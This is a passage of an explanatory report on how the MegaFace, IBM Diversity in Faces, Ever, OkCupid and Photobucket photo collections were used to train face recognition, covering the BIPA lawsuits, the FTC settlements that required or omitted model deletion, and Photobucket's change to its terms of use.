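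Harvey calculates that each commercial use of MegaFace could amount to 3,311,471 licence violations. This is probably too strong, because a licence's conditions apply when someone does something copyright law would otherwise forbid, and whether training a model qualifies has been disputed. Harvey himself calls commercial use of training data a gray area. The university's position was weaker than that of commercial users, because it distributed 855 gigabytes of other people's photographs without credit, and the duty to name the photographer applies most clearly to distribution.

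MegaFace distributed the pictures themselves, which also removed a protection that YFCC100M had partly preserved. YFCC100M was released mainly as links, though Yahoo was already arranging to host the pictures too. If a parent deleted a photograph from Flickr, a link to it would stop working, but a copy in a MegaFace download would remain.

In October 2019, Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of the New York Times used the identifiers in MegaFace to trace pictures back to the families who had uploaded them. A mother in Illinois had posted photographs of her two children after joining Flickr in 2005, and the reporters found the pictures in the dataset. The labels had no names, but a picture's address led to a Flickr account, and the account often led to a name. The paper by Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman shows a randomly chosen person's pictures with a Flickr account number in the caption.

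Hill also obtained the university's records of who had asked for MegaFace. The newspaper reported thousands of downloads, by organizations including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm In-Q-Tel, TikTok's parent company ByteDance and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii. Harvey found requests from Europol, the Danish and Turkish police, Google, Facebook, Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the head of Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. A request does not prove that an organization trained a product on the faces, and many companies used MegaFace to compare their programs with competitors'. But the requests show that a picture from a children's party could reach a police force without anyone in the family having heard of the dataset.

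Other researchers made new datasets from MegaFace. MegaAge (2017), made with funding from the Chinese company SenseTime, was for estimating age. TinyFace (2018) was for recognizing people in low-resolution pictures, such as those from security cameras, and DiveFace (2019) was for reducing bias. All three existed before the University of Washington withdrew MegaFace.

### Diversity in Faces

Face analysis programs made more mistakes on women with dark skin than on men with light skin. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) attributed this to skewed training data. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, the celebrity benchmark on which Facebook tested DeepFace, 77% of the faces were male, and in another well-known set, 95% had lighter skin. IBM's researchers collected faces because they wanted ways to measure how varied a set of faces is, so that developers could notice the gaps in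 their own data.

IBM's researchers followed the links in YFCC100M, checked that each picture was still online and under a Creative Commons licence, and downloaded it. They dropped faces that were small, blurred, black-and-white or turned away, which left about 970,000. They did not select for age, sex or skin colour, and they acknowledge that the result is not fully balanced because Flickr's users were not. Diversity in Faces was therefore not especially diverse, despite its name. IBM added a set of measurements for every face, under ten headings.

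Three of the headings cover the shape of the face. The software located 19 anatomical landmarks and computed distances and ratios from them, for example

facial index = (height from the top of the nose to the chin) / (width across the cheekbones)

For skin colour, it used an angle calculated from the pixels:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

where L is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and b is yellowness. With b at 15, a skin pixel with a lightness of 70 gives an angle of 53 degrees and one with a lightness of 40 gives −34 degrees, so lighter skin gets a higher value. The remaining headings were symmetry, contrast around the eyes and lips, predicted age, predicted gender, human judgements of age and gender, and pose. Merler and colleagues write that the model they used to predict age was itself unlikely to be fair.

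Unlike MegaFace, Diversity in Faces had no identity labels, so a developer could not use it directly to teach a network which faces belong to the same person. Merler later testified that IBM had never intended the measurements to identify anyone. These points have limited weight under Illinois's biometric law, BIPA, because it covers scans of face geometry, and distances between landmarks on a face are geometric measurements. The team's own history of the field begins with a 1970s system that recognized 20 people from points on the eyes, nose and mouth.

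Merler and colleagues write that dataset makers have to respect both copyright and privacy rules. Yet the only legal check they describe is whether a picture had a Creative Commons licence, which concerns copyright.

IBM gave the data away, though more carefully than the University of Washington had. Applicants filled in a questionnaire and agreed to use the data only for non-commercial research and not to identify the people shown. Merler then emailed them a temporary download link.

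### Removal by email

In March 2019 NBC News reported that photographers and the people in their pictures did not know IBM was using the pictures. IBM replied that anyone could opt out. To do so, a photographer had to email IBM links to the pictures, but IBM had not published a list of the ones it held.

Two men who later sued IBM show how hard this would have been. Steven Vance had put nearly 19,000 public photographs on Flickr, and at least 61 of them were in the dataset, about one in 310. Tim Janecyk had 24 out of 1,669. Without a list, either man could only have sent IBM links to everything he had posted and asked it to search. IBM already had the links and could easily have let people look up their usernames. Exposing.ai later built such a tool for part of the dataset, as Harvey describes in *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021).

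Even a good search tool would mostly have helped photographers. Janecyk photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. A woman he photographed in 2010 could not have searched for her face and would not have known his username or the link, and he could not have told her about the dataset.

Removal also did not affect copies that IBM had already sent out. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022) describes two of these, which a contractor working for Microsoft and an intern at its research laboratory downloaded in February 2019. The contractor could not remember where he had saved his copy, if he had saved it at all, and Microsoft could not find out. The intern thought hers was on her laptop, but Microsoft later found a copy on a server in New York. If Microsoft could not locate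 one file despite its resources and a lawsuit to defend, an email from IBM asking researchers to delete a few pictures would have achieved very little.

### The defence that the photographs were licensed

The makers of both datasets relied on Creative Commons licences, and this defence has some force. Flickr's users could have reserved all rights or made their albums private, but they chose licences that let strangers reuse their pictures. A researcher who relied on that permission behaved better than one who scraped pictures from the web without checking any licence. IBM's project also had a public purpose that many of these photographers might have supported.

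The defence that the licences allowed this use fails for MegaFace because its makers ignored the requirement to credit photographers. The defence is stronger for IBM because its research was non-commercial, but Harvey found no usable credits in IBM's dataset either. Creative Commons, the organization behind the licences, later explained that anyone who distributes licensed works in a dataset must follow the licence conditions where copyright applies, though a link to a page with the credits may sometimes be enough.

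Ryan Merkley, who headed Creative Commons in 2019, raised a more serious problem for the defence. He argued that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, may permit such uses of any picture, whatever its licence. If it does, IBM did not need the photographers' permission, and only its caution kept photographers who had reserved all their rights out of the dataset. If it does not, the conditions of each licence apply in full. In both cases, the licence gives no permission from the people shown. Merkley called copyright a poor tool for protecting privacy, and thought that privacy, research ethics and surveillance were matters for public policy that copyright licences could not settle.

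Harvey observes that choosing one of these licences made a picture more likely to end up in a face dataset. A parent in 2006 who wanted to let a school or local newspaper reuse a photograph could not choose a licence that allowed this but excluded face recognition.

### Five lawsuits in three states

Vance and Janecyk, who both lived in Illinois, sued under BIPA, not copyright law. Janecyk filed against IBM in January 2020, in *Janecyk v. International Business Machines Corporation*, and Vance filed his own complaint. In July they sued four companies that had obtained the dataset from IBM: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst. They proposed to represent everyone in Illinois whose face was in the dataset.

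| Defendant | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Judgment for Microsoft without a trial, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judgment for Amazon without a trial, October 2022 |
| IBM | Plaintiffs dropped the case for good, May 2023 |
| FaceFirst | Plaintiffs dropped the case for good, October 2023 |
| Google | Settlement on undisclosed terms, October 2025 |

#### Why the claims survived at first

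A defendant can ask a judge to dismiss a case before anyone has gathered evidence. The judge then assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. In September 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras denied most of IBM's request to dismiss a biometric data suit, according to Law Street Media's *Court Denies Most of IBM's Motion to Dismiss in Biometric Data Suit*. In March 2021 Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the claim that Microsoft had collected biometric data without consent to proceed in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2021).

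The main obstacle was that BIPA applies only to events that happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The plaintiffs had lived and uploaded their pictures there, but Flickr was in California, IBM's researchers were in New York, and Microsoft was in Washington. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that the judge wanted evidence that a complaint could not provide, such as where a company had accessed the data. So the plaintiffs got the chance to question employees and demand documents.

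#### What the evidence showed about Microsoft

The contractor downloaded the dataset in Washington while designing a test for a face recognition product that Microsoft was considering buying. He cropped some of the faces and ran Microsoft's face recognition software on them, then decided that the pictures were unsuitable because their quality was poor and they did not look like passport or driving licence photographs. The intern downloaded it in New York for a study of how people judge the similarity of faces. She needed several pictures of each person, saw within about half an hour that the dataset did not have them, and used something else.

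Judge Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for Microsoft in October 2022. He accepted that Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the dataset in a Chicago data centre, but held that this would not be enough, because the relevant part of BIPA concerns how a company obtains data, not where it stores them. He also distinguished the Facebook case, in which Facebook had scanned pictures that people in Illinois uploaded to its service. Here, other organizations had collected the pictures and measured the faces in them before Microsoft obtained the dataset.

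The plaintiffs also argued that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, but this claim failed because they had no evidence that Microsoft had gained anything from their biometric data. The facts support this, although the statement by Microsoft's lawyers that "Microsoft did not use the dataset" slightly oversimplifies them. Someone did briefly run face recognition on Flickr users' faces as a test, but he did not use IBM's measurements, and there was no sign that the test improved any product.

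Amazon won on the same day and on similar grounds. Both companies had evaluated the dataset and decided against using it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022).

The ruling on location leaves a large gap in the law's protection. Anyone in Illinois who deals directly with a company such as Facebook can sue it. But if a website in one state passes their pictures to a researcher in another, who measures the faces and sends the results to a company in a third, the last company may owe them nothing. The claim weakens as more parties handle the photograph, and most training datasets pass through several.

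#### Whether training counts as profit

BIPA also forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data. In April 2021 Robart dismissed this claim against Microsoft but allowed it against Amazon, because the plaintiffs alleged different uses of the dataset. They said that Microsoft had used it to improve its products, and that Amazon had put the faces into Rekognition, its face recognition product, where police could search them. Robart treated the alleged search service as close to selling access to the data itself, though he noted that the evidence might show that Amazon had never done this.

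His distinction is close to the one between a training set and a gallery. Profiting from a gallery that holds someone's face may break the rule, while profiting from a model improved by training on that face generally does not. Google (2024), defending this reading in a court filing, points out that the rule has no exception for people who consent. If the rule covered improved products, a company could not sell a face recognition system even when everyone in the training data had agreed. That is a good argument for reading the rule narrowly. The separate duty to get a written release before collecting the data still applies, but the plaintiffs' difficulty in enforcing it was location.

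#### How the Google case ended

According to Google's May 2024 filing, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint against the company in March because it described no relevant conduct in Illinois. She let the plaintiffs try again, which they did in April. The court record does not support Inside Privacy's account, which groups Google with Microsoft and Amazon as companies that won at summary judgment, the stage after both sides have gathered evidence.

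In the new complaint, the plaintiffs said that Google had about 1,200 employees in Chicago, including engineers who worked on its Pixel phones, and that it had wanted diverse faces to improve the phones' face unlock feature. Google answered that having an office in Chicago did not mean it had used the dataset there, and that the articles the plaintiffs cited did not mention the dataset. Courthouse News' *After setbacks, Google privacy suit moves forward* reports that, at a hearing in October, Freeman said that if nothing important had happened in Illinois "then this case is over", but that she could not read the evidence in Google's favour at this stage.

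In December 2024 the judge let the consent and unjust enrichment claims continue and dismissed the claim about profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024). The two sides then settled. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) dates the report of their agreed dismissal to 10 October 2025. They had 60 days to carry out the terms, which they did not disclose, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

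Google may have settled because it had used the faces, or because settling cost less than proving it had not. The case against IBM was the most likely to lead to a ruling on whether measuring a million strangers' faces in their friends' and relatives' albums broke the law, since IBM had measured the faces itself. The plaintiffs dropped the case before any judge decided that question.

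## The US Federal Trade Commission's cases on Ever and OkCupid

Two FTC cases concern companies that held customers' photographs and allowed their use in training face recognition. Everalbum, which ran a photo backup app called Ever, trained its own models on its customers' photographs. OkCupid, a dating site, gave its users' photographs to an AI company called Clarifai. The FTC can act against deceptive companies anywhere in the United States, whereas the people who sued over Flickr photographs had to show that something important had happened in Illinois. The FTC can also demand documents before it decides whether to bring a case.

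### The Friends feature

The Ever app stored copies of people's photographs so that they could free up space on their phones. Users could also import pictures from Facebook, Instagram or Dropbox. About 12 million people worldwide had installed the app, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Everalbum.

In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which grouped each user's photographs by the faces in them. Users could then tag each person with a name or nickname that other users could not see. Everalbum switched face recognition on for all mobile app users, and at first nobody could switch it off.

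In May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, Everalbum began asking users in the European Union, Illinois, Texas and Washington state whether they wanted face recognition, and kept it off unless they clicked Yes. All three states had laws on biometric data. Everalbum didn't ask users elsewhere until April 2019.

About 300,000 people answered the pop-up, and roughly a quarter of them turned face recognition off. In advice to other businesses, the FTC reasonably took this as a sign that customers care about the setting, although the group was small compared with the 12 million installations and people who answer pop-ups may not be typical.

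In July 2018 Everalbum also published a help page about face recognition. There it told users that by having the feature turned on they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use the embeddings of people in their pictures. For most users this was untrue, because Everalbum had turned the feature on for them and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also said users were confirming they had "the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos", which for a wedding album would have meant asking every guest pictured.

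### Four training datasets

The Friends feature originally ran on publicly available face recognition software, but Everalbum soon began developing its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it built four training datasets by combining millions of faces from users' photographs with faces from public datasets that the FTC does not name.

Everalbum used scripts to select faces that were sharp and large enough, were not duplicates and did not come from a closed account. Each face also had to belong to a tagged person with some minimum number of pictures, so a woman who tagged her mother in a private album was helping Everalbum select training data. For three of the four datasets, the scripts excluded any face that Everalbum's software estimated to be under 13, though a 12-year-old who looked 14 could have been included. The complaint does not identify the dataset that lacked this filter.

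Everalbum also left out some users because of where they lived, which it judged from their internet addresses, or because of their settings.

| Dataset | Users left out | What Everalbum did with the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None by location or setting | Tested it, then discarded it |
| April 2018 | Residents of the United States and the European Union | Tested it, then discarded it |
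| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union | Submitted it to a US government laboratory that compares the accuracy of face recognition systems |
| August 2019 | Everyone who had not turned face recognition on or clicked Yes | Used it in Ever and in products for business customers |

In April 2018 Everalbum left all Americans out of its training data, but two months later it added back those from all but three states. The complaint does not include a reason for the change. Everalbum had tested and discarded the model trained without Americans, so that model may have performed poorly.

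Everyone whose album went into the August 2019 dataset had said yes to a pop-up asking whether Ever should use face recognition "to automatically create albums of you and your friends". This makes the dataset seem the most respectful of the four, but the pop-up did not mention training or Paravision (previously Ever AI), the name under which Everalbum sold face recognition to other companies for security, access control and payments. Customers received the technology but not the photographs. Still, a user who wanted a sorted album had not agreed to help build a security product. The complaint describes no dataset for which Everalbum had informed consent, even from its own users.

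### Photographs from closed accounts

About 36,000 people had deactivated their Ever accounts since January 2017. The app warned them that they would permanently lose access to their pictures, and the last button they pressed was marked "DELETE". In answer to some customers' questions, Everalbum's staff said that deactivation would permanently delete everything in the account. Everalbum did not delete the contents of any deactivated account until at least October 2019.

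The scripts skipped closed accounts, so Everalbum does not appear to have added these people's photographs to a training dataset after they left. But the photographs of someone who left in 2019 could already have been in a dataset from 2017 or 2018, and the complaint does not describe any step to remove them.

### What Everalbum had to delete

Everalbum agreed to settle in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the settlement final that May by a vote of 4–0. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had to delete:

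- within 30 days, all photographs and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, all face embeddings made from the pictures of users who had not expressly consented to this
- within 90 days, all models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with images from Ever's users.

Ever had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If a court or a law required it to keep something, such as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

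The rule on models was the strictest. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user had consented to it, but it had to destroy any model trained on users' pictures, even one trained only on pictures from users who had clicked Yes. This avoided a dispute over what each user's pictures had contributed to a model, which would have been hard to settle because a company cannot simply remove the effect of one user's pictures from a trained network.

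The order also set rules for any consumer product the company offers in the United States in the future. Before making an embedding from a user's pictures or training face recognition on them, the company must tell the user every intended purpose, in a notice separate from its privacy policy and terms of use, and then get express consent. Everalbum's old pop-up would not meet these requirements. But the order requires consent only from the user who supplied the pictures, so the company would not have to ask the mother whom a user tagged as "Mom" before training a model on her face.

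### Chopra's case for deleting models

Earlier FTC privacy settlements had usually dealt only with the data a company should not have had. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, also covered algorithms derived from the data, although the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) wrote that Everalbum's settlement appeared to be the first to require the deletion of work product made from such data. Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt, however, while Everalbum was still selling face recognition.

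Rohit Chopra, one of the five commissioners who voted for the proposed settlement, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted this with two 2019 settlements he had voted against, which let Google and YouTube keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data about children, and let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. He called the new approach "an important course correction". The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* likewise argues that a company allowed to keep its model keeps what it gained by breaking the rules.

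This is a good argument for the remedy in general, but it only partly fits the charges against Everalbum. The FTC brought two charges, both about false statements. The first was that the help page misled users about whether face recognition was on, from July 2018 to April 2019 according to the complaint. Everalbum compiled three of its training datasets before that period and the fourth after it. The second charge was about closed accounts, which the scripts skipped. So neither alleged deception directly gave Everalbum the faces it trained on. Some people may have kept uploading pictures because the help page reassured them, and some of those may have ended up in the August 2019 dataset, but the FTC did not allege this.

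The FTC described the training in detail but did not charge it as a violation in itself. A judge might have asked why the company should have to delete its models over a misleading help page, but Everalbum agreed to the order, so no judge had to decide that question. The case shows that the FTC can obtain model deletion in a settlement, but it does not establish when a court would order it.

Chopra also regretted that Everalbum paid nothing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless it has already written a specific rule against that practice, and it had settled scores of privacy cases without writing one. Everalbum risked a fine only if it later broke the order. The fine could then be up to $43,280 per violation, according to the FTC's settlement announcement.

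Finally, Chopra urged Congress not to override state laws like those in Illinois, Texas and Washington with a weaker federal one, because Everalbum had taken more care with people in those states. The complaint supports his point. Everalbum asked residents of the three states for permission eleven months before it asked other Americans, and it left their faces out of the June 2018 dataset while using other Americans' faces. The company had the technical means to treat everyone this way, but it seems to have done so mainly where it faced a legal risk.

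### Paravision's compliance report

Everalbum closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement, and later renamed itself Paravision. When the order became final, the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

The order required the company to report on its compliance after a year. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC promised the World Privacy Forum that it would publish the report. The FTC did publish it. Doug Aley, Paravision's chief executive, swore to the report's accuracy on 5 May 2022.

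In its report, Paravision wrote only one sentence about deletion, stating that it had sent the FTC written statements on time confirming that it had deleted what the order covered. It did not say how many face recognition models it deleted, when or how, and it did not mention an outside check. The report includes about thirty forms on which employees confirmed that they had received a copy of the order. The earlier sworn statements may contain more detail, but Paravision did not attach them.

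Aley also swore that Paravision had not trained the technology it was selling on any data from Ever. The company wrote that it now used only public datasets, pictures of employees who had consented in writing, and pictures bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, whose contracts require them to obtain consent. This is a clear improvement on using customers' albums without telling them, but outsiders cannot check most of it because the report does not name the public datasets or the suppliers. Paravision states that it reviews the licences of public datasets, but the photographs in MegaFace were licensed too, and a licence does not show that the people pictured consented.

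### OkCupid's photographs go to Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of Clarifai, emailed Maxwell Krohn, a founder of OkCupid. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and had realized that "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes the email from court documents.

OkCupid and Clarifai did not do business together, but OkCupid's founders had all invested in Clarifai, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. One founder was still president of Humor Rainbow, the company that ran OkCupid. Another had become chief executive of Match Group, LLC, part of the dating group that had bought OkCupid in 2011. Humor Rainbow's president and chief technology officer both helped arrange the transfer.

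Clarifai got access to nearly three million photographs, along with each user's demographic and location data, without paying or providing any service in return. The companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photographs. OkCupid therefore had no contract to enforce if Clarifai passed them on or kept them indefinitely.

The complaint does not list the demographic details. If they included age, sex or race, they would have been useful as labels, because Clarifai sells software that Reuters reports can analyse all three from a face. A developer using Flickr pictures would have had to estimate these details or pay people to guess them, as IBM did for age and gender.

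OkCupid's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and other companies in its group, and when the law required it. For any other sharing, OkCupid had promised to inform users and give them a chance to opt out. Clarifai did not belong to any of the permitted categories, but OkCupid neither informed users nor let them opt out.

### Exposure and denial

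In November 2014, two months after OkCupid had shared the photographs, the FTC asked the company about its data sharing as part of an unrelated investigation. OkCupid answered that it had not shared users' personal information with outsiders except in aggregated or anonymized form. The FTC closed that investigation in 2015. *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc* (Harvey, 2023), a magistrate judge's ruling, gives these details. The judge, G. Michael Harvey, is not the Adam Harvey who audited MegaFace.

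The transfer became public in July 2019, when Zeiler told the New York Times that Clarifai had built a face database with OkCupid pictures and had access to them because some of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. An OkCupid spokeswoman replied that Clarifai had contacted the company in 2014 about a possible collaboration and that they had not made a commercial agreement. This was accurate but incomplete, since OkCupid had given Clarifai the photographs for free. The FTC alleges that OkCupid also told users who wrote in that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was "false".

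Before the end of that month, Match had finished an internal investigation and sent Clarifai a letter. According to Judge Harvey, Match demanded that Clarifai destroy any profile pictures it had copied and any "derivative works" made from them. Match may have meant this to include trained models. If so, it asked for model deletion a year and a half before the FTC asked the same of Everalbum. Clarifai confirmed to the FTC that it had deleted the data almost seven years after Match's letter.

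The Times article led the FTC to open a new investigation, and in March 2020 it sent Match a formal demand for information. Match handed over about 600 pages by the end of May, but eventually listed 271 documents it was withholding, mostly as confidential legal communications or preparation for litigation. Many concerned Match's response to the newspaper. The FTC suspected that Match was labeling ordinary press work as legal work, and in May 2022 it asked a federal court to order the release of 136 of the documents.

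Match then tried to keep the dispute out of public view by asking to appear in court under a pseudonym and to seal nearly everything, including its own sealing requests. It accused the FTC of abusing the process to embarrass the company. Match argued that there was little to investigate, because OkCupid's users knew that their profiles were public and that others could collect the pictures. In May 2023, Harvey refused to seal the case or to let Match search the FTC's files for evidence of bad motives. He postponed a decision on the 136 documents. The FTC eventually reported that it had successfully enforced its demand.

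Match's point about public profiles has some merit, since anyone who posts a picture on a dating site takes some risk that strangers will copy it. But a stranger would have had to collect the profiles one at a time or scrape them against the site's wishes, without help from OkCupid's executives. The privacy policy was also a statement about what OkCupid itself would do.

A user sued Clarifai under BIPA, but in 2021 a federal court in Illinois held that it had no jurisdiction over the company. Privacy World's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022) reports that Clarifai had sold to only two customers in the state, earning seven cents. As in the Flickr cases, the court did not decide whether the use of the faces was lawful.

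### The 2026 settlement

On 30 March 2026, the FTC filed its complaint in a federal court in Texas together with a settlement that OkCupid's owners had already signed. Both sitting commissioners voted for it. As in the Everalbum case, the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits Humor Rainbow and Match Group Americas, which provides services to Humor Rainbow, from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete OkCupid users' information. Both companies must report on their compliance after a year, create certain records for ten years and answer the FTC's questions. The order lasts 20 years once a judge signs it, and in April the FTC still listed the case as pending.

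Match owns about 45 dating platforms, but the order covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it. The companies do not have to pay anything, tell the users in the three million photographs what happened, or ask Clarifai to delete the photographs. Lawyers at Venable noted that the order lacks the continuing compliance programme found in many earlier FTC privacy settlements (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). The order mainly prohibits the companies from deceiving OkCupid's users about their data, which Section 5 already prohibited, but it adds a penalty if they do so again.

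There was no fine because, as with Everalbum, the FTC had no power to impose one for the violation it alleged. That limit does not explain why the FTC left out a duty to inform users or to seek deletion from Clarifai. Match had already demanded deletion in 2019, so it would have had little reason to object to repeating the request.

### Clarifai's deletion

The order did not mention Clarifai's models, but Clarifai deleted them anyway. On 7 April 2026 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OkCupid data, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties.

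Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but thought the FTC should not have settled for less in the first place. An FTC spokesman dismissed the issue as made up by Democrats. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

Those answers would help show how much Clarifai lost through the deletion. Face recognition improved enormously between 2014 and 2026, so a model trained on the photographs soon after Clarifai received them would have had little commercial value by 2026. If Clarifai was still using the photographs to train new models in the 2020s, it lost much more. In either case, it had more than a decade to use them. Clarifai has held contracts with the US military, though no public evidence links those contracts to the OkCupid photographs.

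### The two orders compared

| | Everalbum | OkCupid |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bound | Everalbum, which had trained the models | Humor Rainbow and Match Group Americas, but not Clarifai |
| Deletion required by the order | Photographs from closed accounts, embeddings made without consent, and all models trained on users' images | None |
| Deletion reported | Everything the order covered | The photographs and data, and any models trained on them |
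| Time from first training dataset or transfer to deletion | Just under four years at most | About eleven and a half years |
| Evidence that it happened | Sworn statements to the FTC and a public compliance report | A certificate to the FTC and a statement to a congresswoman's office |
| Fine | None | None |

The Everalbum order was much stronger, partly because the facts were simpler. One company had made the promises, held the photographs and trained the models, so an order against it could cover both the photographs and the models. In the OkCupid case, the company that had made the promises no longer controlled the copies given to Clarifai. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, possibly because Clarifai had made no promises to OkCupid's users. The Next Web suggests a less likely reason, that Clarifai had received the data through a request and had not initiated the transfer. Clarifai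 did initiate it, by asking for the photographs.

This gives companies a way around the remedy. If Everalbum had given its users' pictures to a separate start-up instead of training models itself, an order against Everalbum alone would not have covered the start-up's models. The FTC could still have tried to charge the start-up, for example with unfairly using data it knew Everalbum had no right to share, but the FTC did not try this against Clarifai.

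In both cases, the FTC relied on the company's own statement that the models had been deleted. A false statement would be risky, because Everalbum made its statements under oath and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. The Everalbum order also lets the FTC demand records and interview staff. Neither the compliance report nor the reporting on Clarifai mentions an independent inspection of the companies' servers.

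OkCupid denied sharing data when the FTC asked in 2014, and the matter was reopened only after Clarifai's founder, Zeiler, gave a newspaper interview five years later. If he had said nothing, the FTC might never have found out. A company that secretly kept a copy of a model would be even harder to catch, because its customers could not tell which photographs had been used to train it.

### When a company has promised nothing

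Both complaints are based on broken promises. If Everalbum had never published the help page or told people that closing an account would delete their pictures, neither charge against it would have applied, even though the four training datasets would have been the same.

OkCupid might have avoided the case even more easily. Its policy allowed sharing with "business partners", a common phrase in privacy policies according to McDermott's *FTC alleges dating app overshared with third parties*. The FTC emphasized that Clarifai had no business relationship with the site. A short contract for Clarifai to provide some small service in exchange for the photographs could have made Clarifai a business partner, or at least made the case much harder to bring, without users being any better informed.

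The FTC has two other options when a company has made no explicit promise. One is to argue that the company deceived customers by leaving out something that would have mattered to them. This argument would be fairly strong against a backup app. Users, whether or not they pay, would reasonably assume that the company is only storing their pictures, and a quarter of Ever users turned face recognition off, which suggests that many would want to know about any other use. The argument is weaker if the company discloses the training somewhere in its terms, although the FTC can object if the disclosure is too well hidden.

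The other option is to call the training unfair. The FTC must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Users cannot avoid training they do not know about, so the FTC could often show the second part easily. Injury is harder to show, because a person whose face was used to train a model has usually not lost money or suffered any harm that they can identify. In the OkCupid complaint, the FTC asserts that consumers suffered substantial injury but never describes the injury, which it did not need to do because it could rely on a broken promise.

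Neither option would do much for people who appear in someone else's pictures, since they are often not the company's customers. This matters more for Ever's albums, which were full of relatives and friends, than for dating profiles, where most photographs presumably show the account holder.

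## Photobucket's plan to license 13 billion stored photographs

Photobucket, a photo-hosting company founded in Colorado in 2003, tried to change its terms before licensing its users' photographs, whereas Everalbum and OkCupid had used photographs in ways that contradicted what they had told their users. Most Photobucket users had not logged in for years, so the company decided to treat their silence as agreement to the new terms.

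### How the archive became valuable

In the 2000s, social networks such as Myspace did not take picture uploads directly, so people put their photographs on Photobucket and posted links to them. At its peak, the site had 70 million users and nearly half of the American online photo market, according to Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) writes in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* that most users left after 2017, when the company imposed hosting fees above the market rate. About 2 million people still used the site in 2024, but Photobucket had kept the pictures of those who left.

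Ted Leonard, chief executive of the 40-employee company Photobucket, told Reuters in April 2024 that he was talking to several technology companies about licensing 13 billion photographs and videos to train image generators. The prices under discussion ran from 5 cents to $1 per photograph and more than $1 per video. Even at 5 cents an item, the whole collection would have brought in $650 million, but Photobucket would probably have earned much less because a buyer could license only the items it wanted. Shutterstock, which sells professional stock pictures, had signed its first AI deals for $25 million to $50 million, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants are on a billion dollar shopping spree*.

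Leonard explained, "We need to pay our bills", and said the income could help the company keep supporting free accounts. A company that can't cover the cost of storing billions of pictures for people who pay nothing may end up deleting them.

### New terms for old accounts

Users had uploaded their pictures with very different expectations. According to the complaint in the lawsuit that followed, Photobucket presented itself as a storage service and repeatedly promised to respect users' rights to their data. The company disputes part of this, saying the terms in force at the end of 2006 do not contain the language the complaint quotes from that year.

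PetaPixel's *Photobucket is in Negotiations With AI Companies to Licence 13 Billion Images* (2024) reports that Leonard said a change of terms in October 2023 had given Photobucket "unrestricted rights" to sell any uploaded content for AI training. In May and June 2024 the company began emailing dormant users to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Goldman writes that users who clicked a link, even the one for deleting an account, had to go through a page asking them to accept new terms. Photobucket answers that the new terms were not in force when it sent those first emails, and that the plaintiffs do not allege that anyone who followed the links then would have seen the new terms.

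A later email was more explicit. In Photobucket's *Important Updates to Terms of Use, Privacy* (2024), sent on 15 July, the company gave users a week's notice of three things:

- From 22 July, anyone who continued to use its services, "such as having us store your uploaded content", would be consenting to the new terms.
- Photobucket could license or sell users' public content to others, who could extract physical measurements from it for AI training "and the subsequent uses derived therefrom".
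- Users had 45 days, until 5 September, to opt out before any sale took effect. If they did, Photobucket would delete their account and everything in it.

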